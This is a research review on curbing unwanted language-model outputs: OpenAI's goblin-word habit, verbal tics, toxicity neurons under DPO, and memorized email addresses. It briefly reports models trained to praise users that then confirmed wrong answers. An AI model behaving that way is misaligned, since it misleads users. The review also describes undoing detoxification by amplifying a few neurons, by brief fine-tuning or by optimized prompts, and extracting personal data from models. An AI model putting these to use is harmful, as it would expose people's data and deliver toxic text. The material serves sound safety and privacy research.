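The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which used a prompt asking for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt alone didn't explain this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for answers that suited the personality. When the team compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, the answers with creatures scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward was meant to encourage a style, but goblins were common in answers that had that style, so the training unintentionally rewarded them too.

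This seems to be the reverse of what happens when training penalizes a slur. Rewarding a whole answer raises the probability of every token in it. For words like "the", which appear in good and bad answers alike, the increases and decreases largely cancel, but for a word found mostly in high-scoring answers, the increases add up. OpenAI didn't analyze its training this way, but its findings are consistent with this explanation.

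The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions rose in training samples with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the model mentioned goblins more often, some of its answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the word from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were also common, but most mentions of them were relevant.

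OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the withdrawal, but most of them had come from that personality, so the drop doesn't show that the underlying model had lost the tendency. GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

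OpenAI therefore resorted to a prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning six named creatures or any other animal "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." OpenAI's account gives no separate figures for the effects of the reward change, the filter and the instruction.

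A word filter was a reasonable choice here, because the words were easy to find and the examples containing them could be removed with little loss. But it would not have changed the reward, which could have come to favor some other whimsical word. The list had already grown from two creatures to six. The developers could tell from the property's structure how to detect it and clean the data, but they had to examine the training process to learn why it kept coming back.

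### A controlled version of the goblin habit

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the problem in small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers to ordinary questions, in which every answer mentioned a goblin, and varied only the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

Models trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins often under other prompts. Qwen3-4B mentioned them in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under other prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 60% and 51%. The test prompts included the Codex instruction against mentioning creatures, but the averages don't show how well that instruction worked on its own. When the researchers trained models under prompts for more unusual characters, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4%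 under other prompts.

The same word, taught by the same method, can spread or stay confined depending on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues explain this by how close that prompt is to the model's default character. They averaged the model's activations under each prompt and measured how far this was from the average with no prompt. Across four behaviors, greater distance correlated with less spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

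One of the prompts the researchers tried was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblins stayed largely confined to it, appearing at a rate 62 percentage points higher than under the other prompts. The researchers also ran a version in which the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. Further training under the unusual characters then produced goblins in 73% of answers under the training prompt and 68% elsewhere. The first result appears to contradict what happened at OpenAI, but the second version is probably the closer match, because OpenAI's models went through many rounds of training, some of them on text by earlier models.

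The paper compares different behaviors under one method, which is rare. The researchers also trained models under the same kinds of prompts to praise users who had solved a problem correctly, then tested them on users with wrong answers. The models confirmed the wrong answer in 67% of cases under the training prompt and 46% under other prompts, so this behavior carried over to other prompts far more than talk of goblins did. The comparison calls for caution because a model without this training may already agree with some mistaken users, while it almost never brings up goblins.

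The researchers also found a fairly simple way to prevent the spread. They added a penalty for any change in the model's answers when it had no system prompt. Goblins remained in 61–65% of answers under the helpful-assistant prompt and fell to 4–6% under the others. The penalty doesn't require a list of words, but it only works on a model that doesn't have the habit yet, so this method would have come too late for GPT-5.5.

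### Banning thousands of phrases

Language models often overuse certain words, and goblins are an extreme case. For *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues had the open model Gemma-3-12B write 2,000 stories and compared its vocabulary with that of human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in the model's stories as in the human writing. They then tried four ways of suppressing lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases.

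The crudest method was to forbid the first token of each entry. This also blocks harmless words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 entries, GPT-5's grade for the quality of the writing fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Their second method lets the model complete a forbidden phrase, then returns to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. The ban can be partial. In one of their examples, a user requests an essay about tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next candidate 0.05%. A soft ban cuts the probability of "Tapestry" to about 1%, which is still far above the alternative, so the model can still use the word. At full strength, the method removed every listed phrase without making the writing worse,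 but it made generation 69% to 96% slower, depending on the length of the list.

The other two methods, DPO and the researchers' variant, final token preference optimization (FTPO), change the weights. Both train only on the token where an unwanted phrase begins, but DPO raises one replacement at a time and FTPO raises several. FTPO also keeps the logits of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values, and it stops raising the replacements once they are far enough ahead of the unwanted token.

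| Gemma-3-12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary (untreated = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

These results support the view that a token penalty's side effects come largely from pushing tokens that weren't the target. The researchers tested this more directly by switching off FTPO's safeguards. Without the rule that stops the pushing, the model dropped 98% of the listed phrases, but its writing quality fell sharply to 20. Even for lexical habits, a high suppression rate means little without knowing how the rest of the text changed.

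Some overused patterns, such as "It's not X, it's Y", have no fixed vocabulary. This construction was up to 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human prose. Paech and colleagues described it with search patterns that leave X and Y open, and the backtracking method eliminated it in Qwen3-4B. A property that isn't tied to particular words can therefore still be easy to ban, as long as its form is recognizable.

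In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. Counting how often a construction appears is therefore not enough to show that it is a tic, because the same construction can mark a real distinction in one text and add empty emphasis in another. The researchers also warn that a ban list may change a model's words without changing its judgments. A model that no longer says "Great question!" can still endorse a bad plan. In their review, they found few comparable measurements of such habits in the models current in the fall of 2026.

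### Telling a model what not to say

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to add, but it works least well on the words the model is most likely to say. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

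Telling a model not to use a word can also make the word more likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model broke the rule, compared with 13% of those where it complied. In most failures the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough. For strongly expected words, it lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this gap is built in, since a failure is a case where the word remained likely. The test is also harsher than real use, because the model had to answer with exactly one word and the best one was forbidden, whereas a coding assistant can nearly always answer without mentioning goblins.

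In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a forbidden word after an instruction not to use it, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of their nine open models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretch of text, and related text strengthened this effect more than repetition did. The largest of the newer models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little of this effect or even the opposite. Their main measure compares short and long gaps after the same instruction, so it can't separate the effect of "do not" from that of having just read the word. Several of the models, such as GPT-2, had also not been trained to follow instructions.

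It is hard to tell from this how much the Codex instruction helped. But OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without it, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could have run the same tasks both ways and counted the mentions of goblins.

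## Toxic language inside the network: easy to read, not confined to a few neurons

Researchers have searched several open models for the part of the network that produces insults, and they found neurons that promote swearwords. Insults depend on a fairly small set of words, so a fairly small part of the network might produce them, and developers could then switch it off. Finding these neurons didn't establish how much they matter, and it took some time to get a good answer to that.

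### Finding neurons that promote swearwords

A neuron, in this research, is one unit of a layer's feed-forward network. Each neuron has a value vector, a fixed list of numbers that the network multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. The layer's whole output is the sum over its neurons:

output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, vᵢ is the value vector, and kᵢ is the key vector, which determines which texts activate the neuron. The function σ leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero. Newer models multiply each term by another factor, but the sum has the same form.

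The logits come from the residual stream, so adding a value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this fact to look for toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B. They began with a linear probe, which they trained on most of a set of 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or harmless:

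P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and x̄ is the final residual stream averaged over the tokens of a comment. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing. Training also produces w, a direction in the model's activations that is associated with toxicity.

The researchers then ranked all value vectors by their cosine similarity to w and kept the top 128. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Several of the 128 promote swearwords, while others promote milder abuse such as "delusional" and "hypocritical".

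To test whether the vectors affected toxic output, the researchers subtracted each one separately from GPT-2's final layer while the model continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Subtracting one neuron's value vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245.

### What preference training left in place

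Lee and colleagues next trained the models with DPO. Each of their 24,576 pairs had an opening from Wikipedia, an ordinary continuation and a toxic one. To get the toxic ones, they had GPT-2 write while a program pushed its activations toward the toxic side of the probe. (This may make the probe direction look more important than it would with insults that people had written.)

DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout, and the toxic value vectors were still there. The toxic neurons became less active on the same prompts because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift that kept the residual stream away from the regions where those neurons activate.

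DPO's reduction in toxicity was easy to reverse in GPT-2. Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the model's toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above where it had started. Reactivating eight neurons in Llama-2 restored only part of its toxicity, raising its score from 0.138 to 0.217, compared with 0.359 before DPO.

The reversal shows that amplifying a few neurons tenfold can make a model toxic, but DPO might have reduced toxicity mostly by other routes. Lee and colleagues described the cause of the shift as distributed over many weights, and they did not measure how much of the improvement passed through the toxic neurons. Later work often reduces their paper to the claim that DPO works by quieting a few toxic neurons, which the reversal doesn't establish.

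### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which they revised in 2025, measured it in four models. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, took part in this one as well. Their method was activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another:

1. Run the DPO model on the 1,199 prompts and record each chosen neuron's average activation over the 20 tokens generated per prompt.
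2. Run the original model on the same prompts with the chosen neurons fixed at those averages and everything else left alone.
3. Score the output. If the chosen neurons account for DPO's effect, the original model should now be about as polite as the DPO model.

Setting neurons to zero would be simpler, but *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) points out that this can put a network into a state it never normally reaches, causing side effects unrelated to the behavior under study.

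Yang and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, each at least 91% accurate, and labeled the 256 neurons most aligned with each probe as toxic. The table shows their main results for two of the models. They scored toxicity with Detoxify. F1 measures how much a model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real text, so higher is better.

| Change to the model | GPT-2 Medium, toxicity | GPT-2 Medium, F1 | Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 |
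|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.193 | 0.496 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.221 |
| Subtracting the probe direction | 0.310 | 0.191 | 0.335 | 0.187 |
| Patching 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.193 | 0.488 | 0.225 |
| Patching every neuron that DPO made less toxic | 0.139 | 0.170 | 0.278 | 0.207 |
| Editing 55% of neurons by 1% | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.241 | 0.196 |
| Editing 60% of neurons by 1% | 0.159 | 0.181 | 0.183 | 0.193 |

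In GPT-2, patching the toxic neurons lowered the score by 0.080, while DPO lowered it by 0.335, so these neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. A stricter definition, which counted only neurons with an offensive word among the ten tokens they promote most, gave shares ranging from 0.4% to 20%.

The exact share depends on the method. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated 31.8% by switching the neurons off, and another, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, estimated 4.9% by adding up contributions to the probe direction. All of these figures are well below half, so most of DPO's effect comes from somewhere else. The neurons Lee and colleagues found still matter, because 24% is a large share for 256 neurons, which are only 0.26% of those in GPT-2 Medium.

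### Small shifts in half the network

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to the toxic direction:

contribution of neuron i = mᵢ (vᵢ · w) / ‖w‖

DPO barely changes vᵢ, so a neuron's contribution changes mainly through its activation mᵢ. Suppose a neuron's value vector has a projection of +2 on the toxic direction. If its activation falls from 0.30 to 0.25, its contribution falls from 0.60 to 0.50. A neuron with a projection of −2 reduces the total by the same amount if its activation rises from 0.25 to 0.30, because its contribution goes from −0.50 to −0.60. A search for toxic neurons would miss this second neuron because it promotes the opposite of toxicity.

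Activations can also be slightly negative. Yang and colleagues therefore used four groups to classify the neurons whose contribution had fallen, based on whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The groups are about the same size in Llama, but in GPT-2, neurons with negative activations make up 90% of the total.

Patching all four groups together lowered GPT-2's score to 0.139, further than DPO had. In Llama, it reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect. Patching only the neurons with positive activations and toxic value vectors, the group Lee and colleagues had focused on, lowered GPT-2's score to 0.407 and Llama's to 0.488.

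The experiment is good evidence that DPO's effect comes from many small changes that mostly cancel out, but weaker evidence that the four groups are separate mechanisms. Together the groups contain every neuron that moved in the desired direction, between 52% and 58% of all neurons, and the researchers picked them after seeing how they had moved. The remaining neurons moved the other way, and patching those raised GPT-2's score to 0.853. Leaving them out gives the patched model an advantage over the DPO model, which includes both kinds of change. Yang and colleagues also found practically no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they called the shifts largely random.

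### An edit that needs no training

If small shifts are enough, it should be possible to make them directly. Yang and colleagues took the 55% or 60% of neurons in each group that were most strongly aligned with the probe, positively or negatively, and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. This requires no preference pairs or new weights.

At 55%, the edit slightly beat DPO on toxicity in GPT-2 and tied with it in Llama. At 60%, it was clearly ahead in both, but which method damaged Llama less depends on the measure. The 60% edit lowered Llama's F1 by 14%, compared with 2% for DPO. Yang and colleagues call the F1 losses slight. The edit did better on their other measure of language quality, perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 7 to about 8 with the 60% edit and to 15 with DPO.

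They also tried the edit without a probe. They averaged the model's internal representations of five swearwords, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the difference as the toxic direction. Editing 60% of neurons this way brought Llama's toxicity score to 0.258, not far from DPO's 0.241. The method clearly benefits from the fact that insults depend on word choice, since it is hard to think of ten words that would give a direction for uneven indentation or for agreeing with wrong arithmetic. But because Detoxify was the judge, the result is little evidence about politely worded contempt.

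Even for swearing, a single direction is a simplification. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers extracted three directions, corresponding roughly to strong curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed toward toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. Deleting a neuron with such a vector could make one kind of toxicity rarer and another more common.

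### Evidence for a more concentrated mechanism

Other researchers have reported that relatively few neurons can reproduce most of DPO's effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed their activations and patched the top 20,000, or 3% to 6% of each model's neurons. This restored over 90% of DPO's effect on harmful answers, while patching random sets of the same size did nothing.

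The conflict with Yang and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 neurons, about 80 times as many as 256, and chose them because they had changed, not because they promoted toxic words. The tokens those neurons promote have no obvious connection to safety. Their patching also copied fresh activations from the DPO model at every token, which passes much more information than a fixed average. And they studied harmful answers in general, including dangerous advice, where the right response depends on the request. Both results are evidence against a small store of toxic neurons, but they differ on how widely the effect is spread.

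In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's changes were small and scattered over many tokens and layers, as Yang and colleagues would expect. But the changes were largest in the neurons most aligned with toxicity or most opposed to it. A correlation over all neurons can easily miss this, because it includes the many neutral neurons and shifts of opposite sign cancel out.

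Their own method, REPO, makes more concentrated changes. A small classifier predicts from the activations at each token whether the text is toxic or harmless, and training changes the language model until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. A second objective keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. In GPT-2 Medium, REPO's toxicity score was only slightly lower than DPO's, at 0.206 compared with 0.224, but its effect was much harder to undo. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised REPO's score to 0.294 and DPO's to 0.357. Prompts optimized to bring the toxicity back raised DPO's score to 0.660, above the untreated model's 0.513, but left REPO's at 0.208. In Gemma-2B the same attack made less difference, with final scores of 0.217 for REPO and 0.269 for DPO.

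REPO's changes fell mainly on the toxic tokens. When the researchers applied the classifier to averages over stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes spread out and the method worked less well. So it helps that insults make up only a few tokens of a text, even if they depend on many of the network's weights.

These findings are discouraging for developers who want to delete neurons, but not conclusive. *Whispering Experts* (2024) selects neurons by how well their activity detects toxic text, while Lee and Yang selected them by the words they promote, so failure with one set does not mean the other will fail. *SGM* (2025) weakens the more accurate detector neurons more, multiplying each neuron's activation by 2(1 − AUROC). A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps a fifth of its activation, and one at chance level keeps all of it. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of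 DPO* (2024) removes toxic directions from the weights instead of selecting neurons. This approach fits the evidence better because a direction can be easy to find even when thousands of neurons contribute to it.

### Why toxic training data can make a model easier to detoxify

Removing toxic text from the training data could backfire if steering and preference training depend on a clear internal direction for toxicity, because the model would have fewer examples from which to form one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from the forum 4chan that made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points.

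Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Pushing against one then disturbs the others. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In a toy experiment, tiny transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream had to represent twelve different sequences. The largest overlap among twelve directions in four dimensions cannot be lower than √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Sequences that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement than the others, and the gap closed as they became more common.

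For the Olmo models, the researchers trained a separate toxicity probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none, and more heads had very accurate probes. The difference is modest, and probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, so the evidence for the proposed explanation still comes largely from the toy experiment.

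The effect on steering was much bigger. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of the 30 most suitable heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and measured damage by the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
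| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores but damaged the model considerably, raising its loss to 3.23. It is fairer to compare medium steering of this model with strong steering of the clean one, because their losses are similar. In that comparison, the model trained on 4chan data was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The extra data may have helped most with toxicity that contains no toxic words, as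 in ToxiGen.

Toxicity after steering rose again once the proportion of toxic data exceeded about 10%, although it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the ToxiGen score similarly fell from 38.9 with clean data to 27.5 with 10% toxic data and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. With supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the score improved by less than two points at any proportion. These figures come from one model size, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment.

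They also attacked the models with optimized prompts that ask for harmful content. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model with toxic data and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, a gap of 15 successes could easily be due to chance.

This is consistent with the good results for filtering in the 2023 experiment, which involved no later steering or preference training. Filtering may still be the right choice for some kinds of content. *Deep Ignorance* found that it durably kept knowledge about biological threats out of a model. A model may have to recognize insults to avoid them, but it is unlikely to output a fact it never learned. A person's email address is more like a fact than a behavior, so by this reasoning filtering should suit personal data better than it suits insults.

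## Personal data: rare strings that are hard to find and hard to remove

Language models write both real email addresses from their training data and ones they make up. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) includes samples from a fine-tuned model that contain both kinds, often in odd places, such as a passage about a hospital or the credits of a record. Developers may therefore want to stop the model from writing text that looks like an address, or they may want to remove its ability to reproduce one person's real address, and these two goals are easy to confuse.

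A method can make a model write personal data less often without making it forget any particular person's data. Korbak and colleagues mostly measured frequency, because their detector counted invented phone numbers as well as real ones. Conditional training did well on that measure, but this doesn't show that the model had forgotten anyone's address. Conversely, a model that can no longer reproduce one address may still write addresses as often as before.

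### Deleting addresses from the training data

To measure this ability, researchers need to know exactly which addresses a model has seen. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text to which they had added addresses from the published email archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Each address occurred once in the data, and the original model produced none of them. They then gave the fine-tuned model 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and let it continue each for 256 tokens. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in both the output and the fine-tuning data.

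The researchers deleted the extracted addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest and repeated the same prompts. The model always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. The deleted addresses no longer came out, but others did. The researchers repeated the process with those, and it took four updates until no new addresses appeared. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. For comparison, they trained five models on the unchanged data, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions.

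The addresses that leaked in later rounds already had low perplexity in the first model, much like the ones it had leaked. They had probably been close to leaking from the start and became the most likely to leak once the likelier addresses were gone. After each deletion the data still contained plenty of addresses, so the model may have kept writing one in the same sort of place, using the next most likely candidate.

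Leaving out a large share of all addresses worked much better than leaving out the ones that leaked. In another experiment, the researchers trained ten models on between 10% and 100% of the addresses and let each model sample from the 40 most likely tokens at every step. They extracted 283 addresses from the model trained on all of them and 57 from the model trained on half, a drop of 80%. The drop was smaller when the model always chose the most likely token. Leaving out addresses also protected people whose addresses stayed in. The model trained on all the addresses leaked over seven times as many of those in the smallest dataset as the model trained on that dataset alone.

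This is a reason to filter out addresses as a category rather than delete individual ones on request. Deleting one person's address may well work for that person, but the model may output somebody else's address instead. Category filtering also did well in the 2023 experiment.

### How text about one person exposes another

An address can also start to leak well after the model has seen it. Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every tenth of its training and tested each copy. They could not extract some addresses from the first copy trained on them but could extract them from a later one. They call this assisted memorization. Late in training, it was about three times as common as immediate memorization. It occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B as well as in GPT-2 XL, and was less common in smaller models.

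Later training data seems to help make an address extractable by repeating parts of it. For each affected address, the researchers filtered out text matching the names in it from the stretch of data just before the address became extractable, then repeated that stretch of training. The model no longer produced 167 of the 177 affected addresses.

Some of these would have disappeared anyway. In a smaller test, the researchers used entirely fresh training data seven times for each of four addresses, and the addresses became extractable in only 36% of the trials. If that rate held for all 177, about 114 would have disappeared with any fresh data. The comparison is rough, since the name filter left most of the original data in place, but 167 is far enough above 114 to suggest that the overlapping text mattered.

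A second analysis supports the same conclusion. When several addresses shared a first name, the researchers tried to predict which of them would leak. A simple classifier found 87% of the addresses that leaked, and 94% of the addresses it picked had leaked. By far the most useful predictor was how many two-token sequences from the address also occurred in the new data.

Calling an email address "rare, token-specific" understates how much it shares with other strings. The whole address may occur only once in the training data, but its pieces also occur in other people's names and addresses, and training on those can be enough to make the model output it. The results of a privacy test therefore go out of date as soon as developers fine-tune the model on other data.

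### Removing a memorized text from the weights

Retraining a large model after every deletion request is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove memorized text directly from the weights. They often test their methods on canaries, which are random strings they plant in the training data. Nobody could guess such a string, so a model that reproduces it must have memorized it. But canaries may not represent well the text that models usually memorize.

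*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared how well memorized text could be removed when it did and didn't include random strings. The researchers trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus another 100 repeated 128 times each. In a second version of the data, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched them off. A good method should make the model much worse at predicting the memorized text and no worse at predicting new stories.

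One way of finding the neurons, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. It worked very well on the canaries, with little damage to the model. On the natural stories, it removed less of the memorized text and did more damage. The other method, pruning, trains a mask that selects the neurons to switch off. It worked poorly on both kinds of text and also did more damage with the stories. Both kinds occurred equally often, so rarity can't explain the difference.

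### Why natural text is harder to separate

Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about a much simpler model, a network whose two layers multiply out to a single matrix. The network has already learned its general task, using k directions with strengths σ₁ to σₖ. To fit one repeated example, it must now change its output for that example by an amount d.

The network could store the change in a new direction that only this example uses. A developer could later delete that direction without affecting anything else. Or the network could spread the change over the k directions it already uses, plus one more. An earlier result about such networks says that gradient descent, with a suitable starting point and very small steps, ends at the solution whose matrix has the smallest sum of squared entries. The two options increase that sum by different amounts:

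separate direction: d²

spread out: at most 2(σ₁ + … + σₖ)d / (k + 1) + d² / (k + 1)

For example, if there are three existing directions of strength 0.1 and d is 2, the separate direction adds 4 and the spread-out solution adds at most 1.3. Squaring makes one large change add more than several small ones, so training doesn't end at the separate direction, which would be easy to undo.

The proof assumes that the existing directions are weak and that a spread-out solution fits all the data, and it covers a network far simpler than a transformer. A random string presumably shares less with the general task, which would explain why the canaries were easier to remove, but the theorem doesn't show this.

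Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found similar sharing in real transformers. They continued training pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point, one on the original data and the other on that data with some new texts planted in it. The models in each pair differed in little else. In the smallest pair, with 160 million weights each, the model that had never seen the planted texts still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the other had memorized.

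For the other tokens, the researchers copied activations from the model that had memorized a text into the one that hadn't. This could make the second model produce the next memorized token, and sometimes the one after, but practically never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the attention or feed-forward step used the second model's own weights, which had never learned the text. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model stores only part of a memorized passage and fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language. For example, if a passage opens a parenthesis, the model doesn't need to have memorized that it closes later.

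This makes it hard to tell whether a removal method has worked. Gradient ascent, a common method, runs training in reverse to lower the log-probability of the unwanted text. Huang and colleagues tested it, and a variant that changes only a few weights, on passages that the small model GPT-Neo 125M had memorized. After removal, the model could still reproduce 22% of the passages in full when given the original prompts. With about a thousand variations of each prompt, that rose to 56%. More attempts would be expected to recover more passages, but an attacker can also make many attempts. Switching off neurons resisted extraction better, though the model then often repeated itself.

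### A case where removal worked

Researchers have had more success removing only the sensitive string and leaving the text around it alone. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) worked with models that write code. Programmers sometimes leave email addresses, passwords and access keys in files they publish, and a pattern-matching tool flagged such strings in about 18% of 5.3 million Python files. The researchers used the tool to find sensitive strings that the models had memorized, then applied gradient ascent to those strings and ordinary training to the code around them.

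The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Memorization is an average of four measures of how well the model could continue the sensitive strings, and coding ability is its HumanEval score relative to its score before the removal.

| What gradient ascent was applied to | Reduction in memorization | Coding ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 84% | 71% |
| The whole file, with a penalty for changes on other text | 89% | 86% |
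| The sensitive strings only | 94% | 99.99% |

In some of the other models, targeting the strings removed less than targeting the whole file, but it always preserved more coding ability. The results fit what Ghosal and colleagues found with canaries. An access key is close to a random string, while the code around it shares a lot with other code. Gradient ascent on the whole file makes both less likely. Its gradient also stays at nearly full strength after a token has become unlikely, so it keeps damaging the model's predictions of harmless tokens for as long as training lasts.

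The method needs a detector that can mark the exact characters to remove, which is much easier for an access key than for a sentence that reveals someone's illness. Chu and colleagues also prompted the model with the original file for both kinds of measure they used, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that other prompts might recover more. Borkar and colleagues found that removing addresses from the training data exposed others, but they left open whether removing addresses from the weights does the same.

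### Neurons set aside for memorization

If memorized text gets mixed up with general ability during training, developers could try to keep the two apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tried letting repeated texts change only one group of neurons and all other texts change only the rest. The model was worse than an ordinary one because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. Removing the memorizing neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had adapted to them.

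Their better method, memorization sinks, lets every text train most of the network. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are always active. The other 30% form a pool, and each text activates its own selection of about 30% of that pool, the same selection every time the text appears.

This method takes advantage of forgetting. A model partly forgets the details of a text while it trains on other texts, then relearns them when the text is repeated. The neurons selected for a text are inactive most of the time, so they forget less, and the details gradually collect in them. After training, the developers delete the whole pool of such neurons.

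In the experiment with children's stories, an ordinary model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly. When the pool was deleted from a model that had one, the model's loss on those stories rose to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. With the pool deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. In tests on larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones. It therefore removed much of the memorization, but far from all of it.

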